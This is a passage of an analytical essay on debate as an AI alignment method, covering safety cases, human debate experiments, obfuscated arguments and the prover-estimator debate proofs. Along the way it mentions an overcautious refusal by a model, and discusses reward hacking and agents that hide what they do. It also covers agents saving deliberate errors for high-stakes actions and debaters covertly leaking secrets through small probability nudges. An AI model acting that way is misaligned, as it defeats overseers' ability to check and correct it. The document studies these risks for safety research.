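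When stakes are high, Z may be one. Even random errors are then a serious problem, because a 0.1% chance of disaster in each run becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 runs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that rare failures can dominate once a system operates at scale. Still, if errors are random, a developer can reduce the danger by reducing the error rate. This works much less well against an agent that chooses its errors. Cutting the rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would still allow the agent one error every ten runs. It could save that error for the action that matters most, and retraining it afterwards would be too late to prevent the disaster.

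The UK AISI agenda recognises this gap between random failures, which standard learning theory assumes, and failures under a model's strategic control. One suggestion is to average over many outputs so that nobody acts on any single answer. Buhl and colleagues also hope to apply debate to many candidate actions before the agent carries one out. They hope, too, that tools for finding situations where a model would misbehave could supply training data for those situations. They say they are far from confident that any of this will work.

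Errors can also cluster without the agent intending it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the sketch, argues that training on human approval concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of a model also tend to share blind spots, so ten papers that reach the same conclusion may be little better evidence than one. The 2025 sketch had suggested that several independent arguments might together make a decent safety case even if each was flawed. The 2026 paper warns that debate may not help combine such evidence, because it has no good way of handling correlated errors.

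In their conclusion, Buhl and colleagues describe their argument as "not strong with current techniques". They think developers would need much better techniques before relying on arguments of this kind.

### Correct answers that do harm

The calculation above counts an action as bad only if it is incorrect. Many research tasks have several correct answers, and an agent could choose among them for reasons of its own. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the institute's alignment team, gives the example of an agent that advises on which experiments to run first. All its advice is sound, but it never mentions what the developers have overlooked, and these omissions would not count towards the 0.1%.

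The proposed remedy is another game, designed to make the agent choose unpredictably among equally good answers. If eight research plans would all score equally well, Bob secretly approves one and rejects the other seven, and Alice wins only if she picks the approved one. If she always picks plan 3 because it serves some hidden purpose, Bob learns to approve a different one and she never wins. Her best strategy is to choose at random, which wins one time in eight whatever Bob does.

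Random choice would make it hard for Alice to pursue a hidden purpose over many tasks. To show that at least half her answers are harmless, the team also has to assume that every harmful answer has a similar but harmless alternative that scores about as well. For example, removing a hidden security hole from a program might leave the rest of the program unchanged.

A critic replied in the comments that one half is a poor target, because an agent that would otherwise have been harmless might learn from this game to do harm half the time. A co-author of the proposal answered that harmless answers should usually far outnumber harmful ones, and that preventing the agent from choosing flaws that all serve the same plan may be enough in low-stakes settings. The co-author doubted that the method would give the stronger protection needed when one bad answer can cause serious harm. The critic preferred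 to penalise the agent for departing from what a careful human would do, but that requires human work good enough to imitate, which may not exist for a superhuman researcher. The team's analysis also assumes unlimited computing power, and the team was unsure how well the game would work without it.

Some cases may not need a new game. The critic pointed out that ordinary debate would discourage an omission that people can recognise once somebody mentions it, because an answer that includes the missing information should beat one that doesn't. Cases are harder when nobody can explain the problem to a human judge, or when the harm comes from many answers that no reviewer sees together.

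### Honest debaters that disclose too much

In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), Holland, Zhu and Xue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found a related gap in debate itself. They studied what a debater can communicate while making acceptable claims and winning. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses its evidence to hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict on the bridge is still right, although nobody asked about the cause.

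Their proofs concern the 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate. At each step of a long computation, one debater reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the protocol draws the bit using that probability. The opponent can challenge a report that is too far off, but the rules have to allow small discrepancies because honest debaters estimate these probabilities from samples. A debater with a yes-or-no secret can exploit this by shifting every report slightly up for yes and slightly down for no. Each shift is too small to challenge, but someone who reads enough of the resulting bits can work out the secret, just as one can detect a slightly biased coin after enough flips.

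If each nudge has size Δ and the computation has T steps, the information leaked grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the whole secret has leaked. The proofs allow nudges of just under 1/2,400 for the least sensitive computations they cover, with almost no effect on the debater's chance of winning. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 after nearly six million steps. The theorem does not specify a constant factor, so this is only a rough scale, but it suggests that the guaranteed leak is slow.

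Holland and colleagues also propose a countermeasure. The opponent may challenge the average discrepancy over a window of recent steps, where a steady nudge remains after honest sampling errors tend to cancel. Averaging over 10,000 steps can reveal nudges a hundredth the size of those detectable in a single step. With this check, a debater who nudges by a detectable amount has at most a one in 150 chance of winning, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three times in five. The judge has to do more work, and the proof covers only this way of leaking information.

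A leak would not necessarily cause harm, and the paper does not estimate how often it would. The danger to the safety case would be greatest if the company kept debate transcripts and used them in retraining. An agent might then be able to pass information from one run to the next despite the reset, which would weaken the assumption that runs are isolated.

### Whether safety cases carry over to AI

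Specialists in safety engineering make a more basic criticism. AI researchers often justify safety cases by their record in other industries, such as British nuclear power, where regulators have used them since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply that this record supports safety cases for AI only if AI researchers also adopt the methods behind it. Engineers in those industries identify hazards while designing a system, reduce each risk as far as is practicable, and update the safety case until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues think the AI literature concentrates too much on the decision to deploy. An aircraft is safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves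 a decision somebody has already made.

The debate sketch is less exposed to this criticism than a safety case that rests on tests of a finished model. Its argument runs from the design of training through deployment, and Buhl and colleagues say they learned from other industries that a safety case should explain how a system works. But they say little about the developer's organisation, choices made before debate training, or how much remaining risk would be acceptable and who should decide. Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers could borrow established tools for this, such as hazard logs, which record each known danger and who is responsible for reducing it. They are less hopeful about formal proof, which has often been impractical even for much simpler software. The debate theorems avoid some of that difficulty because they describe the game rather than the network's internal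 workings. That leaves the developer to find out whether the network plays as the theorems assume.

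## The case for experiments first, and for a wider set of bets

Only experiments can show whether a network behaves in a debate as the theorems assume, and Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, would put more of the effort into them. The AI companies also rely mainly on experiments, though debate is a smaller part of their plans. Other critics like theory but think it should cover more than debate, and Geoffrey Irving founded his new organisation partly for that reason.

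### Debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI led by four main researchers, Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, who had hired Barnes, tested debate with people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains the idea with the example of a layperson hiring a physicist. A layperson who pays the physicist according to how good the answers look will get lazy and wrong answers, and a developer who trains a model on lay judgements can expect the same. Rules that reward human experts for honesty might also reward models for it.

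In each debate, one expert honestly defended the right answer and another defended a wrong answer by any means. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need careful understanding but little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight of water, but people without much physics find this very confusing.

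At first the debaters exchanged free-form messages, and the team showed the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It planned to compare these judges with others who had seen no arguments, or only one side's explanation. The workers rushed, so the team found smart, motivated judges, let them question the debaters and gave them about an hour. The debates still didn't work reliably. The team then dropped the statistical comparison and set a harder target, which required judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. Beating a baseline by a few points would not have shown that honesty had a systematic advantage.

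From then on the team ran debates until one failed, stated the problem exactly, changed the rules and tried again. Early on, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which points still needed an answer. The team therefore made each side set out a few short claims. The next round dealt with one disputed claim, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute.

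Somebody had to choose which claim to pursue. Judges could only guess, and a dishonest debater given the choice could steer every round to a pointless question and force a draw. The team therefore deducted a small part of the chooser's score for each choice. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is regains those points on reaching it, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no flaw to find.

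Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, more of it goes under water, but that doesn't make the water rise. If it means the ice and the air together, greater displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that step true.

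The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose a meaning to protect that step. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so for human debates the team proposed questioning a teammate who had read only up to the disputed statement.

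Barnes explained the origin of this idea on the podcast AXRP (2021). She had wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were too many to list. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. So experimenters found the fault, but the fix came from theory. The same rule also let Barnes and Christiano extend the 2018 theorem to a larger class of problems.

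### The fault that new rules did not fix

The 2019 team was already worried about arguments too big for either debater to understand. Barnes ran into one while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther, and as the honest debater she couldn't find the mistake in that argument.

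Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has even odds of being true and that neither side can settle. The debater then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first, because logicians count "A implies F" as true whenever A is false. The debater can split both claims the same way, using new statements, and only one of the resulting four will be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an opponent who picks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

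A judge couldn't recognise these arguments by their length, because the honest ones were long too. When Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for their physics questions, they had around 30 claims before they were halfway through. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of one of the final claims to side with the honest debater on it, and Barnes and Christiano thought that was probably unreasonable to expect.

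This history is the best evidence for letting experiments lead. Irving told 80,000 Hours that experimenters found the problem first and that it was easy to describe mathematically afterwards. Years earlier, though, Irving and others had pointed out that the best play might take more computing power than the debaters had. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation, and that the result looked much like honest argument. No theorem had predicted that, and a theorem about players with unlimited computing power could not have.

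The evidence was weaker than its later influence suggests. Barnes told AXRP that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the trick works. Team members had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could produce them at will, but they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes has since acknowledged that her honest debaters may have used poor tactics, and that arguments built on several independent lines of evidence might have held up better.

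The experiments did not lead to a solution either. Barnes described obfuscation as a class of problem that changing the rules could not fix. She also doubted that anyone should trust a protocol with powerful AI merely because people had tried to break it and failed. She hoped for more principled arguments that a rule excludes whole classes of dishonest strategy, which is roughly what a soundness proof provides.

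### Barnes on the prover-estimator proof

In June 2025 the theorists published their proof for prover-estimator debate. Under this protocol, a dishonest debater gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, but an honest debater is sure to win only if its argument is stable.

Barnes called it a big accomplishment to have described the problem in a way that let anyone prove something meaningful about it. But she did not think the proof should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem in practice, and she found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the title a bit misleading. Judges could always have protected themselves by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the difficulty was doing this without also rejecting long honest arguments, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples that she and Christiano had published.

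She saw two possible ways around the problem. It might turn out to be rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because most of what a model knows has a short and stable argument behind it. She could think of exceptions. For example, a model that learned to translate a language without seeing any translations might know what a sentence means but have no argument for it that a person could follow. Alternatively, theorists might find a protocol that recognises when the debaters could locate a flaw if there were one, as they could in a proof about primality tests but not in the factoring argument.

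Finding out whether the problem is rare takes experiments, and Barnes was more excited about those than about pure theory, though she also welcomed work that mixed the two. She wanted informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question and reach the right answer very reliably. Later researchers have often asked only whether debate beats a baseline. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one such design, in which members of New York University's debate team argued about a story the judge had not read. The baseline was "consultancy", where the judge hears a single adviser who is equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. Showing a statistically significant difference takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow, and obfuscation may never come up.

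One author agreed about the experiments, writing that those done since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation and that the team hoped to run more debates with people and build datasets to test for it. The writer of another reply questioned Barnes's verdict on the proof. Barnes may always have known that obfuscation threatened only the honest side's ability to win, this respondent argued, but most people who worried about it did not, and the proof should have changed their view. The same respondent proposed an experiment in which debaters argue before a judge about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters can see the book. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that isn't the book's. The honest one would then have to argue from what makes a proof natural, much as a researcher relies on taste, and nobody knows whether stable arguments exist for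 such judgments.

The theorists and their best-informed critic want many of the same experiments, but they disagree about how much a proof is worth before the results are available. A month before this exchange, UK AISI had included human debates and an obfuscation dataset in its list of open problems.

### The companies' plan

The AI companies have gone much further towards experiments than Barnes proposed. In Irving's account, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to combine character training, models that supervise other models, and monitoring. Character training tries to give a model good dispositions. Anthropic does this mostly by explaining values to the model, with a few hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. The models then help to train their successors, so that supervision can keep pace with ability. Developers also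 watch how the models behave and what happens inside them, and try to remove any bad behaviour they find. Irving has not worked at an AI company since 2023 and says he knows less about Google DeepMind's approach.

The plan depends on good behaviour carrying over from work that people can check to work that they can't. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from early 2026, collects the reasons for optimism. Researchers in the 2010s expected AI systems to learn by trial and error in simulations, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did, and did not know how to teach such a system human values. Language models train on human writing and learn a good deal about values from it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, adds that developers can fail many times and learn from it. He argues that progress has been smooth, and that new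 models cost too much and improve too slowly during training for one to gain a sudden, decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Experiments on how a model's traits are linked give some support to both sides. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code without pointing out the flaws found that it also began to express admiration for dictators. OpenAI more recently found that training on a range of good behaviour improved behaviour elsewhere. Irving's explanation is that models learn from human writing which traits tend to occur together, so changing one shifts the others. If he is right, developers don't have to teach good behaviour one situation at a time, but one badly designed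 reward could also worsen behaviour well beyond the task it was meant for.

Irving thinks the companies' plan could work, but the order of events bothers him. The weaker model comes first and has to help train a stronger one, and nobody knows whether good behaviour survives many rounds of this. If developers already had a perfectly aligned superintelligence, they could safely use it to supervise the training of all the weaker models.

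Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, suggested that more capable models should generalise better, so the old failures of a chatbot such as Sparrow might not recur. Irving replied that Claude Fable, one of the leading models of 2026, had refused to help with a question about his rental contract because it took the request for something like a cyberattack. This is weak evidence, since excessive caution is very different from bad intentions. His better example is reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing the task as intended. Companies have tried very hard to stop it, but the models they release still do it.

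The two also discussed an argument that Reed attributed to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Developers train models on tasks that last a week or at most a month. Taking over the world is not a viable strategy in that time, so training should not teach it. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its parts. A model could draw up a plan within a week and carry it out in steps that each take less than a week, and training does teach skills of that kind. This is a good reply to anyone who doubts that a model could carry out a long plan, but a weaker one to Shah's point that training gives the model no reason to adopt such a plan.

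People at the companies share some of Irving's worry about what happens beyond human level. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Models have since settled famous open problems in mathematics, but a computer can check a formal proof, so this success is little guide to work that nobody can check. Dario Amodei has written that problems seem particularly likely as systems pass human level, because they can then do much more, including hide what they do. The companies' researchers mostly expect to adjust their methods as they approach that point, but Irving fears they will learn too late that they chose the wrong ones.

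Irving argues that theory can rule out bad methods early. Models could supervise other models in many ways, and any method that relies on a model to explain its work to a weaker supervisor could run into obfuscated arguments. Theorists can study now which methods would fail with much stronger models. So far they have mostly found obstacles, and Irving says that no method in use definitely works at scale, even in a simple mathematical model. He attributes the companies' neglect of theory to decades in which experiments kept producing results. "They might be right and they might be wrong," he said, and he would bet on both theory and experiments.

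### More bets than debate

When UK AISI published its alignment agenda in May 2025, one commenter did not expect debate "to pan out" but was glad of the agenda because working out what debate needs had led the team to problems that mattered for other approaches too. The commenter noted that starting from another kind of training, such as learning from human feedback, would have produced a different list of problems. Of the agenda's items, theorems about particular debate rules were the least likely to be useful elsewhere. The commenter also thought some ideas were too large to define first and apply afterwards. One example is systematic human error, since every error looks systematic given a detailed enough model of people.

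One author agreed that some of the results should be useful even without debate. Writing the safety case had also convinced them that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than it had seemed. They found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable.

Irving made a more general argument for breadth in a talk on 28 October 2025, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He described two worlds we might live in, borrowing the device from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five, depending on which unproved assumptions are true. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem. Training produces systems that find and exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant, so defences have to withstand the worst case, and a partial solution may only give people a false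 sense of security. In "Basinland", alignment is a search. Training tends to settle into one of several regions of behaviour, or basins. Mistakes are tolerable and partial solutions add up, because once a model is near a good region, automated methods and the AI systems themselves can move it the rest of the way.

Nobody knows which world is closer to ours, and the answer may depend on how developers train and use their systems. Debate theory seems better suited to Adversaria, since a soundness proof covers every dishonest strategy, including ones nobody has imagined. The companies' plan makes more sense in Basinland. Irving recommended work that would be useful in either world or would help to tell them apart. He also pointed out that people had spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches, so an idea from another field might change a great deal.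 Public-key cryptography, for example, became possible through a few ideas about operations that are easy to do and hard to undo. Even evidence that alignment is very hard could help governments decide how much time is needed.

Some people think they already know which world we are in. At a conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would be disastrous, told Irving that current human institutions could not align one. Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). If Yudkowsky is right, more technical bets won't help much, except by producing evidence that persuades people to stop.

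Resolution, Irving's new nonprofit, gives more specific reasons for not working on debate alone. Complexity theory can't settle whether training would lead to honest play, but learning theory might. Learning theory might also show when during training a developer can most easily influence a model. It wouldn't show which changes to aim for, but debate could be used to judge that. Work on personas might show which traits to adjust. The founders want all this work in one organisation because, if superintelligence is a few years away, groups that compare notes every six months would manage only a few exchanges before it arrived.

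These reasons can favor different choices. Suppose five independent approaches each have a 10% chance of being enough on their own. The chance that at least one works is then about 41%. But if debate is useless without a theory of training, and each has a 10% chance, the chance that both work is only 1%. Resolution's founders hope both that any one success would help and that partial successes will fill each other's gaps, which would make each part easier to achieve than it would be alone. The approaches also may not be independent, since Adversaria could defeat several of them at once.

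The theorists have little reason to resist a wider set of bets, and Irving now runs one. They can still defend having started with a single protocol. Learning theorists could not ask whether training reaches honest play if debate theorists had not defined it exactly. A researcher who began with five loosely described approaches would find it harder to tell which gaps the approaches shared.

### Where the evidence has to come from

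Barnes and the theorists could settle much of their disagreement by finding out how often a true answer has a stable argument that a model can produce, but neither side had data on this when they discussed it in 2025. If nearly all true answers have one, prover-estimator debate may already cover most of the questions that matter, and her examples are rare exceptions. If few do, the protocol will often fail to give an answer on exactly the questions where people need help.

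The dispute over generalisation will be harder to resolve. Researchers can run sandwiching experiments, which measure a supervised model against an expert, but only on questions that somebody can answer. Irving can always reply that superhuman work will be different, and the companies that he has no example of the failure he predicts. A theorem avoids this stalemate only if its assumptions can be tested on today's models and would still hold for much stronger ones.

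Whether proofs or experiments come first matters because time may be short. Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely two or three years away, though he says it could take ten or more. On the shorter timeline, researchers who start with the wrong question may not have time to try another.

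## What was proved up to 2025

The case for starting with proofs depends partly on which questions they cover. By the end of 2025, the theorists had published two main results about debaters with realistic computing power. Doubly-efficient debate works for any question that people could settle by checking a complete written argument, however long the checking took. Prover-estimator debate also works for some questions whose complete argument would be too long to write, but only if small errors don't undermine the argument. Many familiar kinds of reasoning don't meet this condition, including most mathematical proofs as people usually write them.

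### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice does a task and writes down every step. Where a step needs human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. Bob then names one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asks a person at most one question, and rules for Alice if the step is correct and for Bob if it isn't.

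The main theorem is that, for a task that takes T steps, an honest debater can win in time of order T log T, which is only a little longer than doing the task. The judge needs a constant number of human answers, however long the task is. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because computation can't make a wrong step correct. Obfuscated arguments fail too, since Bob has time to check every step.

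This theorem relies on cross-examination and on letting the judge look up single steps without reading the whole record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version that needs neither. Alice describes the state of the computation at its midpoint, Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this with that half. Twenty halvings reduce a million steps to one. The judge must read more in this version, because each description may be as large as the computer's memory.

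People disagree, so the paper also treats human judgement as random. In the caffeine example, Alice might predict a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't object, the protocol picks the answer at random using Alice's probability. Both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can control the result.

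Small errors in these probabilities can add up to a completely different final answer, even if each of T predictions is off by only 1/T. The theorem therefore assumes that, for some number K, changing the probability of each human answer by at most δ changes the final result by at most about Kδ. The number of human answers the judge needs grows as K². When K is about the square root of T, the judge needs about as many human answers as it would take to ask a person about every step.

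A "constant" number of questions can be very large. Even when K is 1, the published rules have the judge collect about 20 million human answers on the disputed step. A more careful analysis would presumably need far fewer, and the version of the proof the team checked in Lean has different constants.

### Questions with no argument short enough to write

Besides following instructions, the theorem covers cases where Alice proposes her own plan with a justification, and the debate checks both. But she must be able to write the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in the prover-estimator paper that, for a large software change, this would mean documenting every part fully enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

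A capable model may know things that it can't set out at that length. For example, it might have learned from millions of programs to recognise code that is likely to fail. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses the possibility that a full justification for such a rule of thumb would be about as long as the model's training data, even though applying the rule takes almost no time. The essay represents these rules as a second oracle, which the debaters can consult but the judge can't. It assumes each answer from this oracle could in principle be expanded into steps a person can judge.

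Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each a heuristic judgement that would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument would have a million steps. If Alice writes only the original 1,000 steps and then expands the one that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. With four such levels, she would write 4,000 steps instead of a trillion. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't allow this shortcut because it requires the full argument.

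### Why protocols have to relativise

To recover the saving, a protocol has to treat the debaters' heuristics as black boxes and open only the few that the debate reaches. Complexity theorists call this kind of black-box treatment relativisation. A theorem relativises if it remains true when all the parties can consult the same oracle, whatever its answers.

The famous theorems about a single untrusted prover do not relativise. One of their main techniques rewrites a yes-or-no computation as a polynomial, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and then asks the prover for the polynomial's value at other numbers, such as 7. A prover who lies about the original computation will almost certainly get one of these values wrong. The technique works when everyone can see the computation's code, but not when the computation relies on an expert's judgement. An expert can say whether a study has a flaw, but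 can't sensibly say what they would conclude if an earlier verdict had been 7. A model's heuristics have the same limitation, because the model learned them from real questions.

Debate theorists therefore look for protocols that work with any oracle. This restricts the mathematics they can use, but a protocol that depended on the inner workings of human judgement or a model's intuition would be useless for the questions that most need debate.

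Researchers can sometimes do without the second debater if they assume more about the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents single-prover protocols for computations that consult an oracle. Li and colleagues describe recent work of this kind, in which either the computation must tolerate some wrong answers from the oracle or the oracle must have an algebraic structure, which human judgement is not known to have.

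The obvious protocol that does relativise is the recursive one, in which Bob picks a step, Alice expands it, and Bob picks again. It fails because of obfuscated arguments. The 2023 group explored a repair in which Bob tests whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument depends on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a certain range contains a factor of the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she only pretends to know it.

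This repair requires Bob to invent problems that he can solve and that look just like the ones in the debate. He can't do this for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. A commenter on the essay asked why Alice wouldn't just say that she didn't know. According to the reply, the team had no useful way to define when two problems were similar enough for that answer to count against her, but a better protocol was on the way.

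### The moves in prover-estimator debate

The better protocol was prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) briefly described in *Prover-Estimator Debate* when the paper came out in June 2025.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He estimates probabilities, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
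2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, using a rule agreed in advance for getting from the subclaims back to the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He may make it depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the claim and compares this with his earlier estimate. If the two differ in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses by the same rule, and if she said "about right" she gets nothing.
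5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. After the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The protocol compares Bob's probability with this answer and pays Alice by the same rule.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more closely Bob's opening probability agrees with her answer.

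The stakes grow by a factor r, the reward ratio, from each round to the next. If the opening payment is worth up to 1 point, the first comparison has a stake of r, the next r², and so on, so the judge's decision at the end has the highest stake of all. (The full paper writes r for the inverse of this number and counts the rounds downwards, but the payments have the same proportions.)

### A debate about floods

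Suppose Alice claims that a river floods more often than it did 50 years ago. As evidence, she offers water-level measurements, insurance claims and layers of mud on the flood plain. Under the agreed rule, the main claim is true if at least two of these records show an increase. In fact, all three do. Let r be 80, so the opening payment is at most 1 point, the consistency check has a stake of 80 and the judge's check has a stake of 6,400.

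If Bob truthfully gives the main claim a probability of 100%, Alice gets 1 point. If he says 20%, Alice replies that this is too low, and he has to choose his estimates for the three records. The table treats these estimates as independent.

| Bob's opening estimate | His estimate for each record | Implied chance that the main claim is true | Consistency check | Judge's check | Alice's expected total |
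|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 95% | 99% | +63 | 0 | 64 |
| 20% | 29% | 20% | Less than 1 | +4,544 | 4,544 |
| 20% | 5% | Less than 1% | −15 | +6,080 | 6,065 |

Bob does best by telling the truth. If he moves close to the truth at the second level after a false opening estimate, he contradicts himself and loses about 63 points. Alice can then accept his 95% as about right and take no more points. If he instead stays consistent by giving estimates of 29%, he loses nothing at first, but Alice then picks one of the records, says 29% is too low, and wins 71% of 6,400 points when the judge looks at the record. In the last row, Bob's lies become more extreme. Alice loses 15 points on the consistency check, because his new estimates imply an even lower number than the 20% she called too low, but she wins many times that from the judge.

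### Why an honest Alice wins

The completeness proof generalises this example. An honest Alice always picks the subclaim on which Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth. If Bob's opening estimate is wrong by more than some margin ε, there is a last round in which his estimate for the current claim is wrong by more than ε. After that, either Bob gives estimates close to the truth, which contradict his earlier one, or the debate reaches the human judge, who exposes the error. Alice gains in that round and neither gains nor loses afterwards.

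She may have lost points earlier, as in the last row of the table, so her gain has to exceed those losses. If the stake in the decisive round is rᵏ, she gains roughly εrᵏ, and she could have lost up to rᵏ⁻¹ in the previous round. The gain is larger only if r is more than 1/ε. When ε is 10% and the reward ratio r is 5, for example, she could lose 1 point and then gain only half a point. The complete proof also has to allow for losses in all the other rounds and for some error in what Bob's later estimates imply, so the paper's main theorem uses a larger ratio of 8/ε, or 80 when ε is 10%.

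The argument needs stability because Bob could otherwise hide one large lie in many small ones. The paper calls a decomposition (ε, ρ)-stable if errors of less than ε in the subclaims change the probability of the main claim by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. The main theorem sets ρ to one half. When ε is 10%, Bob can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points on every subclaim, and the probability his answers imply for the main claim must still be within 5 points of the truth. The flood argument meets this condition. If Bob gives each record a probability of 90%, the implied chance that at least two of them show an increase is 97.2%.

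Now suppose Alice had used ten records and required all ten to show an increase. If Bob gives each one 90%, he implies only a 35% chance that the main claim is true. He could therefore have opened with 35% for a true claim and remained consistent, even though his estimate for each record is only 10 points off. If each record depends on ten further claims, he can give each of those 99% and still be consistent. His error gets about ten times smaller at every level, until the judge at the bottom sees an estimate that is almost exactly right.

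### Why a dishonest Alice gains nothing

The soundness proof has to deal with obfuscated arguments. In the factoring example, Alice claims that N is prime, although both debaters know it isn't. Suppose she divides the numbers up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false, and neither debater can tell which.

Under the older rules Bob had to guess. Now he gives N almost no chance of being prime, and says that each claim has a 90% chance of being true. He can also say that exactly one of them is false, which is why the protocol lets his estimates depend on one another. (Ten independent estimates of 90% would imply a 35% chance that N is prime, and Alice could collect on the contradiction.)

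Alice has to bet against one of these estimates. If she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she has a nine in ten chance of gaining 10% of the stake and a one in ten chance of losing 90% of it. Her expected gain is zero whichever way she bets. To do better, she would need to know something about where the factor is, and she doesn't, so Bob wins the argument about N without locating the flaw.

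To prove that Bob can always do this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Then they look for a test, built from a small number of calls to Alice, that can tell his estimates from the truth on average by at least some amount δ. If they find one, they shift his estimates in the direction the test indicates and look for another. This is online gradient descent, a standard method of making successive small corrections, and its theory limits how many corrections there can be. Once no test can tell Bob's estimates from the truth by δ, Alice's bets can't either, because each bet is a test of this kind. Bob's final strategy consists of his starting guess and the list of corrections, and he can carry it out with a limited number of calls to Alice.

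The paper acknowledges that nobody can run this construction, because every correction requires the true answers. The construction proves that a good Bob exists, but he would have to be found some other way in training.

The proof also allows Bob to use an enormous amount of computation. The amount grows roughly as n³, where n is the length of the question, so the protocol saves work only when the full argument is longer than that. It also roughly quadruples with each subclaim added to a round. The paper treats q, the number of subclaims per round, as a constant because it doesn't depend on n. But for a full argument of n⁴ steps with ε at 10%, the paper's formula puts q at around 160 million, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. No computer could run a Bob that used as much computation as this allows. Worst-case proofs often overstate the computation needed, and a trained model might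 give good estimates with far less, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case sketch, similarly suggested in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the mere existence of a suitable Bob might be too weak a result to matter in practice.

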